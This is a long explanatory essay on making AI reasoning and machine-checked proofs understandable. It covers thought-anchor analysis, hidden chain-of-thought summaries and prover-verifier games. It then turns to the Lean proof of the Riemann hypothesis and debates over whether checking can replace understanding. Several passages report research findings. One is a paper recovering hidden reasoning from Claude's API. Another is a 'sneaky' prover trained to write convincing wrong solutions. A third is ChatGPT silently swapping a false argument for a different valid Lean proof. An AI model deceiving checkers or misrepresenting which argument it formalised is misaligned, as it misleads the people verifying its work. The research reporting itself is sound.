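Let *p*(*a*) be the share of continuations that reach answer *a* with the sentence, and *p*′(*a*) the share without it. The sentence's importance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are:

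importance = Σ *p*′(*a*) ln(*p*′(*a*)/*p*(*a*))

Suppose 80% of continuations grant a loan when the trace includes the sentence "Check whether she has other debts", and 30% grant it when the trace doesn't. The sentence's importance is 0.3 ln(0.3/0.8) + 0.7 ln(0.7/0.2), or about 0.58. It would be zero if the two percentages were equal.

When Bogdan and colleagues resampled a model's reasoning, sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt had more influence than calculations or recalled facts. They call the most influential sentences *thought anchors*. An older method stops the model after each sentence and makes it answer immediately. This makes calculations look most important because the answer often changes after one, even though the model may have been going to do that calculation anyway.

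In one of their problems, the model had to work out how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first leaned towards 20, using the shortcut of counting four binary digits for each of the five digits. The right answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary and takes only three. The sentence where the model begins to doubt the shortcut does more to help a reader understand how it gets from 20 to 19 than the multiplications that follow.

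A trace could be shortened to its plans and changes of direction. This version could help explain why a model took one route instead of another, but it would be a poor choice for someone checking the answer, because it would leave out calculations, and a mistake in one can still ruin the result.

Resampling takes a lot of computation. The traces averaged 144 sentences, so generating 100 continuations for each sentence means about 14,400 per trace. If a typical continuation is half as long as the full trace of 4,208 tokens, analysing one trace takes about 30 million tokens. Bogdan and colleagues' main results come from only 20 traces, which one 14-billion-parameter model generated for ten maths problems. They also tried blocking the model's access to one sentence at a time and measuring the effect on later sentences. This takes less computation, but its results agreed only loosely with those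 from resampling (an average rank correlation of 0.20).

Repetition can also make a necessary fact look unimportant. Steps 2 and 6 of the ten-step loan trace both state the cap, so deleting either one alone might change nothing. Someone who pruned every sentence with low importance would delete both and lose the cap. *Thought Branches* (2025) found that reasoning models often write a deleted idea again later. It proposes measuring the effect of keeping the idea out of the whole trace, and counting how many times researchers have to remove it before it stops reappearing.

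### Summaries in place of the full reasoning

People who can't see the trace can't do any of this. As of late 2026, users of the leading American companies' models generally see a summary at most.

According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for software developers, no setting returns Claude's raw reasoning. Developers can get a summary written by a different model, but with newer models such as Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 they have to ask for it. Anthropic says the summaries preserve the key ideas while preventing misuse. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, which covers GPT-5.5, also describes an optional summary and says the raw reasoning stays hidden. Google's *Gemini thinking* describes summaries of the model's "raw thoughts" and says the summaries may be empty if the model did little reasoning.

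Some other models show more of their reasoning. The Chinese company Moonshot AI returns the full reasoning of Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro, according to its *Use thinking models*. People who run OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models can also read the raw reasoning, but OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* rules out showing it for the models on OpenAI's own servers "for the time being".

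*Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) describes a way to recover hidden reasoning from Claude models and compares that reasoning with the summaries on maths competition problems. The recovered reasoning was about five times as long as the summaries. In the open models' traces that Roytburg and colleagues studied, at most a third of the sentences were near-repeats on average. If Claude's reasoning is similar, a summary a fifth as long has to leave out or compress much more than repetition.

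One summary covered only the end of the reasoning, about how to format the answer, and contained no mathematics. In 9 of 18 traces from Opus models, the hidden reasoning stated the answer before deriving it. A summary that gave only the derivation would mislead readers about how the model found the answer. But these are a few examples from one kind of problem, and the researchers used an AI judge to look for suspicious cases, so the examples don't show how often summaries omit something a reader needs.

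### Training models to write solutions people can check

Developers can train a model to write a trace that is easier to check, instead of shortening the trace afterwards. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues tried this at OpenAI with school maths problems.

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), OpenAI first trained a model from the GPT-4 family only to get right answers. The model began solving each problem in several ways, and its solutions became longer and eventually almost unintelligible. People with limited time made nearly twice as many errors when judging these solutions as when judging less optimised ones.

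The researchers then set up a game between a *prover*, which writes solutions, and a *verifier*, which judges them. The verifier was a much weaker model, with about a thousandth of the prover's initial training computation. Each round had two phases:

1. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using examples from earlier rounds.
2. The prover practises two roles. In the *helpful* role, it earns rewards for correct solutions that convince the verifier. In the *sneaky* role, it earns rewards for incorrect solutions that convince the verifier.

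Sneaky solutions from each round become training examples for the next, so old tricks stop working. In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, which makes him 45. In the first round, the sneaky prover wrote that five times nine is 36. By the third, it multiplied Aliya's age by five instead of three, did the remaining arithmetic correctly and got 75. To catch this mistake, the verifier has to compare the solution with the question.

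To test whether the training also helped people, Kirchner and colleagues collected 15,983 judgements from 75 people, who had 45 seconds per solution. People became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions over the rounds of training. By the end, they were as good at judging them as at judging the starting model's solutions. The starting model had learned from human-written mathematics, and its solutions were easy to follow but often wrong.

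When trained for legibility as well as correctness, the prover improved only about half as much as it did when trained for correctness alone. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a *legibility tax*. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) report accuracies of 60% with the legibility training and 80% without it.

There is weaker evidence that people found sneaky solutions harder to judge as training went on. It comes from a pilot study with ten people, who saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or tiredness may have affected the results. The method also needs problems with known answers and a verifier of the right size. When the verifier was far too small, the prover filled its solutions with meaningless phrases, and when the verifier was as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard to read.

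Kirchner and colleagues suspected that they had increased the legibility tax by requiring one text to be both the model's working and its explanation. They suggested letting one model reason freely and training another to turn the result into a readable solution. They also feared that putting pressure on the reasoning itself might teach a model to hide its intentions, and using two models would avoid that pressure.

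Kim and Lee built such a system from a *solver* and a *translator*. The translator must keep the solver's answer, and it gets a higher reward for a convincing solution when the answer is right and a lower one when the answer is wrong. On a test of 1,024 problems, the solver was right 57.0% of the time and the translator 56.9%. Kim and Lee's own version of the original game was right 22.3% of the time. They note that it could not reason before writing its solution, which may explain part of the gap.

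Kim and Lee used models that were small and old by 2026 standards, and they did not test whether people found the translations easier to check. They call a translation "faithful" if it has the same answer as the solver's text, which is fidelity as defined above. A translator could meet this definition with a clean proof that has nothing to do with how the solver got the answer. That is a problem for someone who wants to know how the solver works, though not for someone who only wants to know whether the answer is right.

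### Changing the display

Another approach is to keep all the steps but present them differently. Chen and colleagues interviewed experienced users, who checked steps by searching the web or comparing them with what they already knew. One wanted a tool that "reviews each step and flags possible errors".

Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, compared four ways of displaying solutions to school maths problems, three of them interactive. They analysed results from 125 students at two American universities, each of whom used one format. The interactive text and graph formats showed one step at a time, and the code format let students run through lines of simplified code. All three put the question and a summary of its key numbers beside the solution, and used the same colour for a quantity wherever it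 appeared.

| Format | Judged the solution correctly | Found the wrong step | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 seconds |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 seconds |
| Interactive code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 seconds |
| Interactive graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 seconds |

Both measures of accuracy were significantly higher with all three interactive formats than with ordinary text. The differences in time were not significant, nor were the differences in judging accuracy among the interactive formats.

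Nine of the ten solutions each student saw were wrong, so a student who rejected everything without reading it would have scored 90% in the first column, more than the average for any format. The second column is better evidence that the formats helped, because students had to say where the mistake was. We can't tell which feature helped, since the interactive formats added several at once. Zhou and colleagues also report identical test statistics for accuracy, finding the wrong step, and time, which looks like a copying error.

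The solutions had only four to seven steps. A graph with seven boxes is easy to understand, but a graph of a typical trace from the *Thought Anchors* experiment would have 144 boxes.

### Persuading without informing

A short, clear account can make people more willing to accept a result without making them better at judging it. In an extreme example, Kirchner and colleagues rewarded a prover only for convincing the verifier. In early rounds, the prover ended up with fewer than 20% of its answers correct. A company that chose its summaries by customer satisfaction might make a similar mistake.

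Even an improvement in people's overall accuracy can be misleading. Suppose one in ten of the bank's decisions is wrong, and a loan officer reviews them with and without a prose summary:

| | Right decisions she accepts | Wrong decisions she rejects | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the summary | 80% | 70% | 79% |
| With the summary | 95% | 40% | 89.5% |

She looks much more accurate with the summary, but she misses twice as many wrong decisions. The summary has mainly made her more trusting, which raises her overall accuracy because most decisions are right.

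The objection is therefore a good reason to distrust satisfaction ratings and overall scores, but it doesn't apply to every simplification. Researchers can test whether it applies by measuring separately how often people accept right results and how often they reject wrong ones. Kirchner and colleagues gave people equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions, so trusting everything would not have raised their scores. In Zhou and colleagues' study, each student saw only one correct solution, so the results are much better evidence about how often students catch mistakes than about how often they reject correct solutions.

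### Building simple models from the start

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues that we should use models people can understand in the first place instead of trying to explain black boxes. A *black box* is a model that is too complicated for people to understand or that its owner keeps secret. Rudin thinks that trying to explain these models is likely to perpetuate bad practices and could cause great harm in areas such as criminal justice and healthcare.

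*The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) makes a similar case. It accepts black boxes for low-stakes work such as online advertising, but questions whether they are ever necessary for high-stakes decisions. It recommends aiming for an understandable model that is as accurate as the black box, and says that most people never try to build one.

The example of the self-employed applicants supports this argument. If a short account matched the bank's program in every case, the bank could use the account to make its decisions. An account that fails to match in some cases will mislead somebody. This applies only to accounts of the whole program, because a slice can be a completely accurate explanation of one applicant's fee without being able to replace the program.

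One reply is that some tasks have no known simple model. A bank may be able to score loans with a few questions, but nobody has a short list of rules for writing software or solving competition maths problems. Kirchner and colleagues cite face recognition, which people do easily but can hardly explain. They also argue that correctness matters more than understanding, especially when the stakes are high. Rudin's supporters can answer that this assumes the two conflict, when a simple model might be just as accurate.

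Simple models can also become complicated. XCON's rules were readable, but DEC found them harder and harder to change. People can misuse even a model that stays simple. In the apartment experiments, those who could see a formula with three numbers were worse at correcting its mistake. Starting with a simple model therefore helps most if someone keeps it small and has time to look for its weaknesses.

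The bank could easily test Rudin's advice by building a short table of points from its records and checking whether the table predicts who will repay as well as the 4,000 rules do. If it does, applicants could add up their own scores and nobody would need a summary of the old program. Otherwise, the bank would at least know how much accuracy it would lose by using the table.

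## The Riemann hypothesis proof: from 17 million lines to 76,000

If the bank replaced its 4,000 rules with a table of points, it might lose some accuracy. In November 2026, a team at Anthropic replaced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with one about 200 times shorter. This involved no such trade-off, because both versions prove the same theorem. In early December, mathematicians were still trying to understand why the theorem is true.

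The *Riemann hypothesis* of 1859 states that the zeta function, a formula that encodes the prime numbers, equals zero only at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and at complex numbers whose real part is ½. Maier explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (2026) that the hypothesis gives the best possible limit on how far the number of primes up to a given size can be from its expected value. Lean, a language for writing proofs, lets a computer check every step of a proof.

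The mathematician Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, found the original proof with the company's AI model Claude and made it public on 20 November 2026. It also covers the generalised hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function. He published a four-page note and the Lean code, but no paper. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, as a treemap*, an online map of the code, counts 175,187 modules (files) and 17,374,215 lines. According to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026), that is probably more Lean than people have ever written. At ten seconds a line, reading it once would take about 24 years of full-time work.

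The proof is correct. But "correct" answers only two of the three questions a reader might have:

| Question | Who can answer it | Answer in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Does the formal statement mean what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis? | People who read a short file | Yes |
| Is every step valid? | Computers | Yes |
| Why is the theorem true? | People who understand the argument | Still open |

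### Reading the statement

A computer can't tell whether a formal statement means what its author intended. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives an example based on Fermat's Last Theorem, which concerns positive whole numbers. He writes in Lean that *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ never equals *c*ⁿ when *n* is at least 3. The statement is false, though it looks right, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts it as properly written.

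Nobody could prove that version, so people would notice the mistake. A statement that differs from the intended one but is true and easy to prove is more dangerous, because its proof will pass the computer's check.

*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reproduces the one line of Lean that defines the hypothesis. In words, if zeta equals zero at *s*, and *s* is neither 1 nor a negative even number, then the real part of *s* is ½. The definition excludes 1 because zeta has no finite value there. This definition, which Alpöge did not write, was already in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and experts had vetted it.

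His own statements about L-functions needed a fresh reading. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* examines them clause by clause and finds that two depend on a strict inequality. Without it, both would be false, because they would cover genuine zeros with real part 0.

Other theorems are much harder to read. Buzzard discusses a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of finite symmetries. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and he had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the difficult ones carefully. He also looked at the 290 papers with Lean code that OpenAI released in October 2026, and found that in about 38 of them the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never claimed that it did.

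### Checking the steps

The day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that both the statement and the proof are correct. Andrew Sutherland at MIT and Michael Rubinstein at the University of Waterloo also ran their own checks, which Rubinstein (2026) lists in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. Each check rules out a different way for the proof to fail:

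| What could be wrong | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Some of the code doesn't work | Compile all 175,187 modules | No errors |
| The proof assumes something nobody has proved | List every axiom the final theorems depend on | Only Lean's three standard axioms |
| The code proves a different theorem | Compare the theorem with a separate file that uses only Mathlib | Exact match |
| Lean's own checker has a bug | Run independently written checkers | All that could process the proof accepted it |

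The last check matters because Lean has had a bug of this kind before, as Buzzard mentions. Two of the independent checkers, con-leche and con-ron, come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false proof, provided ordinary set theory is sound.

None of the checkers found a mistake, though older versions of two stopped because they didn't support one type of definition. Another ran out of its default number of steps on five modules, but accepted them once Sutherland raised the limit.

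Con-leche checked about 1.47 million definitions and results in three minutes and 15 seconds. Fatigue doesn't affect a program, so the way human errors add up over a long proof hardly applies here. But the report only shows whether the proof passed, so a person who reads it learns nothing about prime numbers.

### Maps of the argument

Naskręcki's *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an online atlas, divides the proof into 14 components and sums it up in three steps:

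1. Arithmetic sets an upper limit on certain sums over prime numbers.
2. Analysis shows that a zero with real part above ½ would break the limit.
3. Symmetry then rules out zeros with real part between 0 and ½, because each of them would have a mirror image above ½.

A numerical example shows roughly how step 2 works. If there were a zero with real part 0.7, the sums up to *x* would swing up and down by an amount proportional to *x*^0.7. The limit from step 1 is *x*^(½ + 9ε), where ε can be as small as we like, so we can choose ε to make the limit *x*^0.51. When *x* is 10¹², *x*^0.7 is about 250 million, while *x*^0.51 is only about 1.3 million, and the gap widens as *x* grows. The limit only has to hold on stretches from *Y* to *Y*^(3/2), such as from 10,000 to a million, for larger and larger values of *Y*.

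Naskręcki tested this division by cutting the proof in two places and checking the part after each cut. In one test, the limit on the sums was assumed, and Lean verified that the Riemann hypothesis follows from it. A mathematician can therefore study steps 2 and 3 while knowing only one inequality about step 1. Simon and Parnas recommended narrow connections like this one.

Most of the difficulty is in step 1, which uses chains of about √*x* *theta lifts*, constructions that carry highly symmetric functions from one setting to another. When *x* is 10¹², each chain has about a million lifts. The atlas links these parts to the code, but Naskręcki has checked only some of them individually.

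The treemap covers the whole proof but explains less. It draws each module as a rectangle and shows which modules use which. The longest chain of modules, each importing the next, has 203 links, so the proof is much wider than it is deep. A reader who followed that chain would read about 20,000 lines if its modules are of average length, but she would keep meeting results from other modules she hadn't read. The treemap also labels modules by area of mathematics, but the program that assigns the labels agrees with a language model's classification only about half the time.

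### A guide with thirteen gaps

Rubinstein has gone furthest towards an account that a mathematician could read. He worked with the AI tools Claude, Codex and Gemini to write a guide in the style of classical number theory, limited to the zeta function. The first version, from 21 November, had 164 pages, and the second, a day later, had 265.

The guide deduces the Riemann hypothesis from an upper bound on a weighted sum over powers of primes and two estimates that it proves from published theorems. It reduces the upper bound to thirteen hypotheses stated in classical terms, but proves none of them outright. It also works through the simplest case in full and lists what Rubinstein still has to write up.

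Computers have checked the entire proof, so these gaps are only in the explanation. The guide therefore avoids the problem of obfuscated arguments, in which nobody can find the one false claim. A reader can study one of the thirteen hypotheses at a time and accept the other twelve on trust, though she also has to trust that the guide's version of each hypothesis matches something in the code.

### Removing what nobody uses

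Volunteers started a project called rh-trim to shorten the proof by automatically deleting anything that the final theorems didn't need. According to Jay's (2026) report for the Chinese outlet QbitAI, *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, they could remove at most about 8% of the code, and the trimmed version never compiled.

This is partly because Claude had to build so much from scratch. The final argument takes up only 6.6% of the code, and the rest builds the tools for it, including established theories that were missing from Mathlib. Pruning can't remove a tool that something else uses, even if the tool is far more elaborate than necessary.

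On 25 November, Luke Sernau, a researcher at Anthropic, released a rewritten proof that he had made with colleagues and Claude. Claude wrote all the code and documentation, while the people gave direction and advice. There are two editions:

| | Original | Readable edition | Compact edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | About 15 million | About 300,000 | About 76,000 |
| All lines, with comments and blanks | 17.4 million | 477,000 | 113,000 |
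| Files | 175,187 | About 800 | About 800 |

Sernau said he couldn't reveal much about the method, but he outlined it. The team first *unrolled* the definitions, replacing each name with what it stands for, until they had one long, flat proof. They looked for simplifications in that proof, then rolled the result back up into new definitions.

Unrolling definitions can expose redundancy. Suppose one file defines an applicant's "free income" as her pay minus her existing repayments. A second file defines her "total income" as free income plus existing repayments, and sets the bank's cap at 30% of total income. Every line is used, so a program that looks for unused lines will find nothing to delete. If we unroll the definitions, the cap becomes 30% of (pay − repayments + repayments). The repayments cancel, leaving 30% of pay, so we can delete both definitions.

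The details that Parnas wanted modules to hide can include work that another module immediately undoes. Neither module looks wasteful by itself, so Sernau's team had to remove the divisions between modules before they could see the waste.

Unrolling was not enough for some parts of the proof, which needed completely new arguments. One of these let the team drop all the material connected with Vandiver's conjecture, another problem in number theory. Someone who studies the short proof can learn why the Riemann hypothesis is true, but may not learn how Claude first proved it, because some of the arguments are different.

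Rubinstein checked the compact edition the next day. Its five theorems are identical to the originals, and six checkers accepted it. Jay says a computer with 12 processor cores can build it in one to two hours. The original took 21 hours on a powerful cloud machine.

Sernau's version may not stay the shortest for long. When it appeared, a developer working at home with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol on a $100 subscription had covered about 70% of the proof in 35,000 lines. At that rate the full proof would take about 50,000 lines, though the remaining 30% may have been the hardest part.

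### Why the shortest version isn't the readable one

At ten seconds a line, the code in the compact edition would take about five weeks of full-time work to read, and the code in the readable edition about five months. Yet Sernau's team offers the longer edition to people who want to understand the proof.

Much of the extra length helps the reader. The readable edition has a clearer structure and a navigation guide, and about 177,000 of its lines are comments or blanks, compared with 37,000 in the compact one. Its code is also four times as long. Lean has commands that search for the proof of a small claim, so a single line can stand for dozens of steps that the computer finds but a reader has to work out in her head. An author who wants as few lines as possible will use these commands freely, and may also replace three concrete results with one general result that covers all three but is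 often harder to grasp.

Line count is therefore a poor measure of how hard a proof is to understand, much as operation count was for the small models in Slack's experiment. Cutting 17 million lines to 300,000 surely helps a reader, because nobody can read 17 million, but it is much less clear that cutting 300,000 to 76,000 helps.

Page counts are even less reliable. In his announcement, Alpöge said a written version was more than 250,000 pages long. Three days later he wrote on X that this had been a joke and that he had made the text long on purpose, as Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Landymore says the real length is 60,000 pages. By then the larger number had spread. Jay used it to estimate that the compact edition corresponds to a paper of just under 1,300 pages. With 60,000 pages, the same calculation gives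 about 310. Neither estimate is reliable, because a line of the compact edition probably contains more mathematics than a line of the original, and would need more explanation.

### What people understood by early December

When Sernau released the two editions, no mathematician had read all of either one, and neither came with a paper. Alpöge had not yet mastered much of the surrounding mathematics when he announced the proof.

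One obstacle to understanding the proof is the number of subjects it covers. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) collects early reactions, including one from the number theorist Filippo Nuccio, who said the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Few people know all of that, so several specialists may need to read even a well-written account together. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects that distilling the ideas will take years. Terence Tao compared three AI-assisted results from that day by how "digested" they were and ranked this one last because it existed only in Lean.

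A readable proof can still be wrong. On the same day, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft proof of the generalised hypothesis that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. About eight hours later, Vakil added that several people had reported problems they had found in it with the help of AI models. By contrast, mathematicians could rely on Alpöge's proof, though they couldn't yet follow it.

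Interest in closing that gap is high, even among those who dispute whether an unread proof counts as progress. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* reports that hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December to hear Jack Thorne talk about the proof.

### When the written proof is a different proof

Writing explanations of a formal proof makes a new kind of error possible, in which the text and the code both look fine but contain different arguments.

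Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, show how easily this happens. They gave ChatGPT a false proof of a true statement, that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The proof wrongly factorised the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which gives −1 at *x* = 0, where the expression equals 1. When they asked for the same argument in Lean, ChatGPT instead used the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), and returned a valid proof. A user who saw only that the code compiled might conclude that the original argument was sound.

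The same thing can happen in serious research. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in a finite time. It published a paper along with Lean code. One step in the paper limits how sharply the output of an operation can vary, given how sharply its input varies. In simplified form, for a whole number *m*:

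| Version | To control *m* derivatives of the output, we need to control |
|---|---|
| Paper | *m* + 4 derivatives of the input |
| Lean code | *m* + 5 derivatives of the input |

The Lean version is weaker because it assumes more about the input. It also uses a different method from the paper. Both add up infinitely many terms, but the terms shrink faster in the code than in the paper, which requires one more derivative. In a second example, the code uses a different argument to prove a different bound on the effect of pressure.

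Bastounis and colleagues argue that the Lean check doesn't guarantee that the written argument is correct. They do not claim that the paper is wrong, and their examples don't cast doubt on the theorem, because the code proves it using the weaker bound. But someone who cites the paper's stronger bound in new work would be relying on a claim that the code doesn't prove.

They also show that translating mathematical prose faithfully is, in general, harder than the halting problem, the task of determining whether a given program will ever stop, which no algorithm can do for all programs. This result covers every possible text, including hopelessly ambiguous ones. Authors can make the translation much easier by stating exactly which formal result each written claim corresponds to.

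The Riemann proof doesn't have this problem yet, but only because it has no paper. Rubinstein's guide will be open to it at each of the thirteen hypotheses. If the guide states one of them slightly more strongly than the code proves it, a reader could follow every page and still be relying on a step that no computer has checked.

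## Whether checking can replace understanding

If someone proved the Riemann hypothesis, computers might confirm the proof within a day, but mathematicians might need years to learn why it works. Some philosophers think a reliable check is enough to justify believing a result. Others think people sometimes have to grasp the reasons themselves, for instance to build on a proof or to challenge a loan refusal.

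### Trusting a reliable process

In *Grounds for trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) defend scientists who believe the results of simulations that nobody can follow step by step. If scientists had to check every step before believing a result, they would have to give up most of what they learn from computers.

Durán and Formanek start from *reliabilism*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman's theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman compares such a process to a reliable espresso machine. A good cup from it, unlike a lucky cup from a bad machine, makes the next cup likely to be good too, whether or not the drinker knows how the machine works.

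*Computational reliabilism* applies this idea to simulations. If a researcher believes a claim because a simulation produced it, and the simulation is reliable, then the belief is justified. Goldman didn't require believers to have any evidence that their process is reliable. Durán and Formanek do expect researchers to give reasons for trusting the methods they use to test a simulation, and they list four sources of evidence. The last column of the table applies these to the bank's loan program:

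| Source | Question about a simulation | Question about the loan program |
|---|---|---|
| Verification and validation | Does the code solve the equations correctly, and do its results match measurements? | Does the program apply the 4,000 rules as written, and do the people it approves repay? |
| Robustness | Do differently built models agree? | Does a differently built program refuse the same people? |
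| History | Have these techniques worked before? | Have similar programs worked at other banks? |
| Expert knowledge | Do specialists accept the assumptions and expect results in this range? | Do experienced loan officers find the decisions sensible? |

In one example of robustness, researchers compared two simulations of an epidemic in Italy, one representing individual people and the other representing populations connected by travel. The simulations agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak, but one predicted that 5–10% more of the population would be affected. The researchers traced this gap to a simplifying assumption about how people mix. The comparison therefore supports the predicted timing of the peak better than the predicted size of the epidemic.

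The four sources differ in strength. Durán and Formanek consider expert knowledge weak by itself and verification much stronger, because verification rests on mathematics. But climate scientists have too little data for thorough validation, so they rely more on experts. Each source also needs support of its own. For example, a simulation that needs random numbers is unreliable if its random number generator is faulty. Durán and Formanek admit they can't say where this chain of support ends.

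They also answer Julian Newman, who thinks opacity is a symptom of poor engineering because people can understand well-designed modules. They reply that good engineering itself creates some opacity, since modules hide details from the programmers who use them, which is why Parnas recommended modules.

The home-care program in Arkansas is a good test of these criteria. Similar grouping systems had long been used elsewhere, but that history could not reveal a coding mistake by one supplier. The system's founder found the mistake through verification, when he worked out a client's case.

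Durán later extended the theory from simulations to algorithms in general. *Beyond transparency* (2025) bases trust on evidence from outside the algorithm, such as test results and the skills of its developers. According to *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024), Durán's newer criteria include the social processes through which communities come to accept a system. This evidence seems weaker than the rest, because a community can accept a faulty system for years.

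Reliability is also a property of the process, not of any single result. Suppose the bank's program makes 100,000 decisions a year and 99% of them are right. The bank has good grounds for believing each decision, including each of the 1,000 wrong ones. An applicant who thinks hers is among the 1,000 can't use the program's record to show it. The record may also provide little evidence about whether refusals are right, because the bank sees whether the people it approved repay but never whether the people it refused would have.

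### The four-colour theorem

Mathematicians have argued since the 1970s about whether checking can replace understanding. The four-colour theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring regions match. In a proof published in 1977, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken supposed that some map needs five colours and considered the smallest such map. They showed that it must contain at least one of more than a thousand arrangements of regions. They then used a computer to help show that a map containing any of these arrangements can't be the smallest, which is a contradiction.

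Appel recalled that the audience at an early talk about the proof split by age. People over 40 could not believe that a proof by computer was correct, and people under 40 could not believe that 700 pages of hand calculations were.

In 1979, the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that the proof changed what "proof" means. Secco and Pereira (2017), in *Proofs Versus Experiments*, reconstruct the argument as follows:

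1. Traditional proofs are convincing, *surveyable* (people can look through and check them) and possible to write in a formal language.
2. The four-colour proof is not surveyable, because nobody could check all the computer's calculations in a lifetime.
3. People trust the computer because of evidence about how computers behave, as they would trust a laboratory instrument.
4. The theorem therefore rests partly on an experiment, and mathematicians who accept it have changed their concept of proof.

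Paul Teller replied in 1980 that Tymoczko had confused a proof with the checking of a proof. If a good mathematician writes a proof that Teller can't follow, it is still a proof in the ordinary sense. The same is true of a computer's proof that no mathematician can follow. A possible error is a reason to doubt whether the proof is correct, but it doesn't make it a new kind of proof.

Teller's reply is convincing about what a proof is, but it leaves open what kind of reason people have for believing a theorem based only on a computer's report. Dag Prawitz accepted in 2008 that knowledge gained this way depends partly on experience. But he thought a computer's report that it has found a proof can deserve more trust than a similar report from a person.

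Secco and Pereira also point out that Tymoczko used "survey" in several senses, and they separate two of them using a distinction from O. Bradley Bassler. A proof is *locally* surveyable if a person can check each step, and *globally* surveyable if they can grasp why the steps together prove the theorem. Someone who checked every move in the million-move Hanoi solution without knowing why the strategy works would have surveyed it only locally.

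Better software can address doubts about whether a computer-assisted proof is correct. In *Letter to Mathematical Intelligencer* (1986), the computer scientist John McCarthy argued that the four-colour proof should use computers more. He wanted a single run of a program that people had already proved correct. By 2008, Georges Gonthier had produced a version of the whole proof that a computer can check from the axioms.

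This did not satisfy many mathematicians. William Thurston, whom jasonhong quotes in a forum comment, thought the controversy had little to do with doubt about the theorem and instead reflected "a continuing desire for human understanding of a proof".

### Proofs that people can share

In December 2026, De Toffoli and Duede argued in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof must be shareable and intelligible, so that mathematicians can grasp its ideas and pass them on. Mathematicians value proofs partly because they provide *non-testimonial* reasons, which don't depend on anyone's word. In principle, a mathematician can check a proof alone.

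De Toffoli and Duede acknowledge that ordinary proofs have gaps and small mistakes, and that mathematicians often rely on one another's results. The usual defence of such proofs is that someone could, in principle, turn them into complete formal ones, which makes the formal proof the ideal. De Toffoli and Duede think the flood of AI-generated formal proofs may lead mathematicians to choose a different ideal.

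Those who accept a machine check can appeal to an older definition of proof. Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, recalls that David Hilbert defined a proof as a sequence of formal statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from two earlier statements, *A* and "if *A*, then *B*". The definition doesn't mention a reader. Landymore quotes the organisations behind Lean and Mathlib as having "full confidence" that the Riemann proof is correct.

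They can also answer the point about testimony, because anyone with a suitable computer can run an independent checker on the shorter Riemann proof instead of taking Anthropic's word for it. That person does have to rely on a machine, but a mathematician who checks a long proof by hand relies on a fallible memory.

The phrase "in principle" is also a problem for De Toffoli and Duede, because a person could in principle check all 17 million lines by hand in about 24 years. If that doesn't count, their requirement must concern what people can do in practice, and whether a proof meets it then depends on how much time and training those people have. Their case is stronger on intelligibility, because someone who spent 24 years checking lines might still not know why the theorem is true.

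For some uses, checking a proof is enough, even if no one understands it. Many published theorems assume the Riemann hypothesis, for example. If a proof of the hypothesis passed its checks, mathematicians could drop that assumption without understanding the proof. But they couldn't adapt its method to a new problem until someone understood the method.

### Tao's case for digestion

Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, doesn't need a new definition of proof, because he asks what mathematicians should value. He starts with the goal of solving as many problems as possible and adds what it leaves out, until he has five stages:

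1. Find a proof.
2. Verify it.
3. Explain it clearly.
4. Have other mathematicians digest it, accept it and use it in their own work.
5. Make it part of the standard theory, with "its right proof rather than its first proof".

Tao considers the last stage the most valuable and the slowest. In the past, progress on one of these goals usually brought progress on the others, so mathematicians could reward whoever solved a problem first. AI can break this link by producing proofs much faster than people can digest them. Tao therefore wants mathematicians to give less credit for being first and more for explaining, refereeing and incorporating results.

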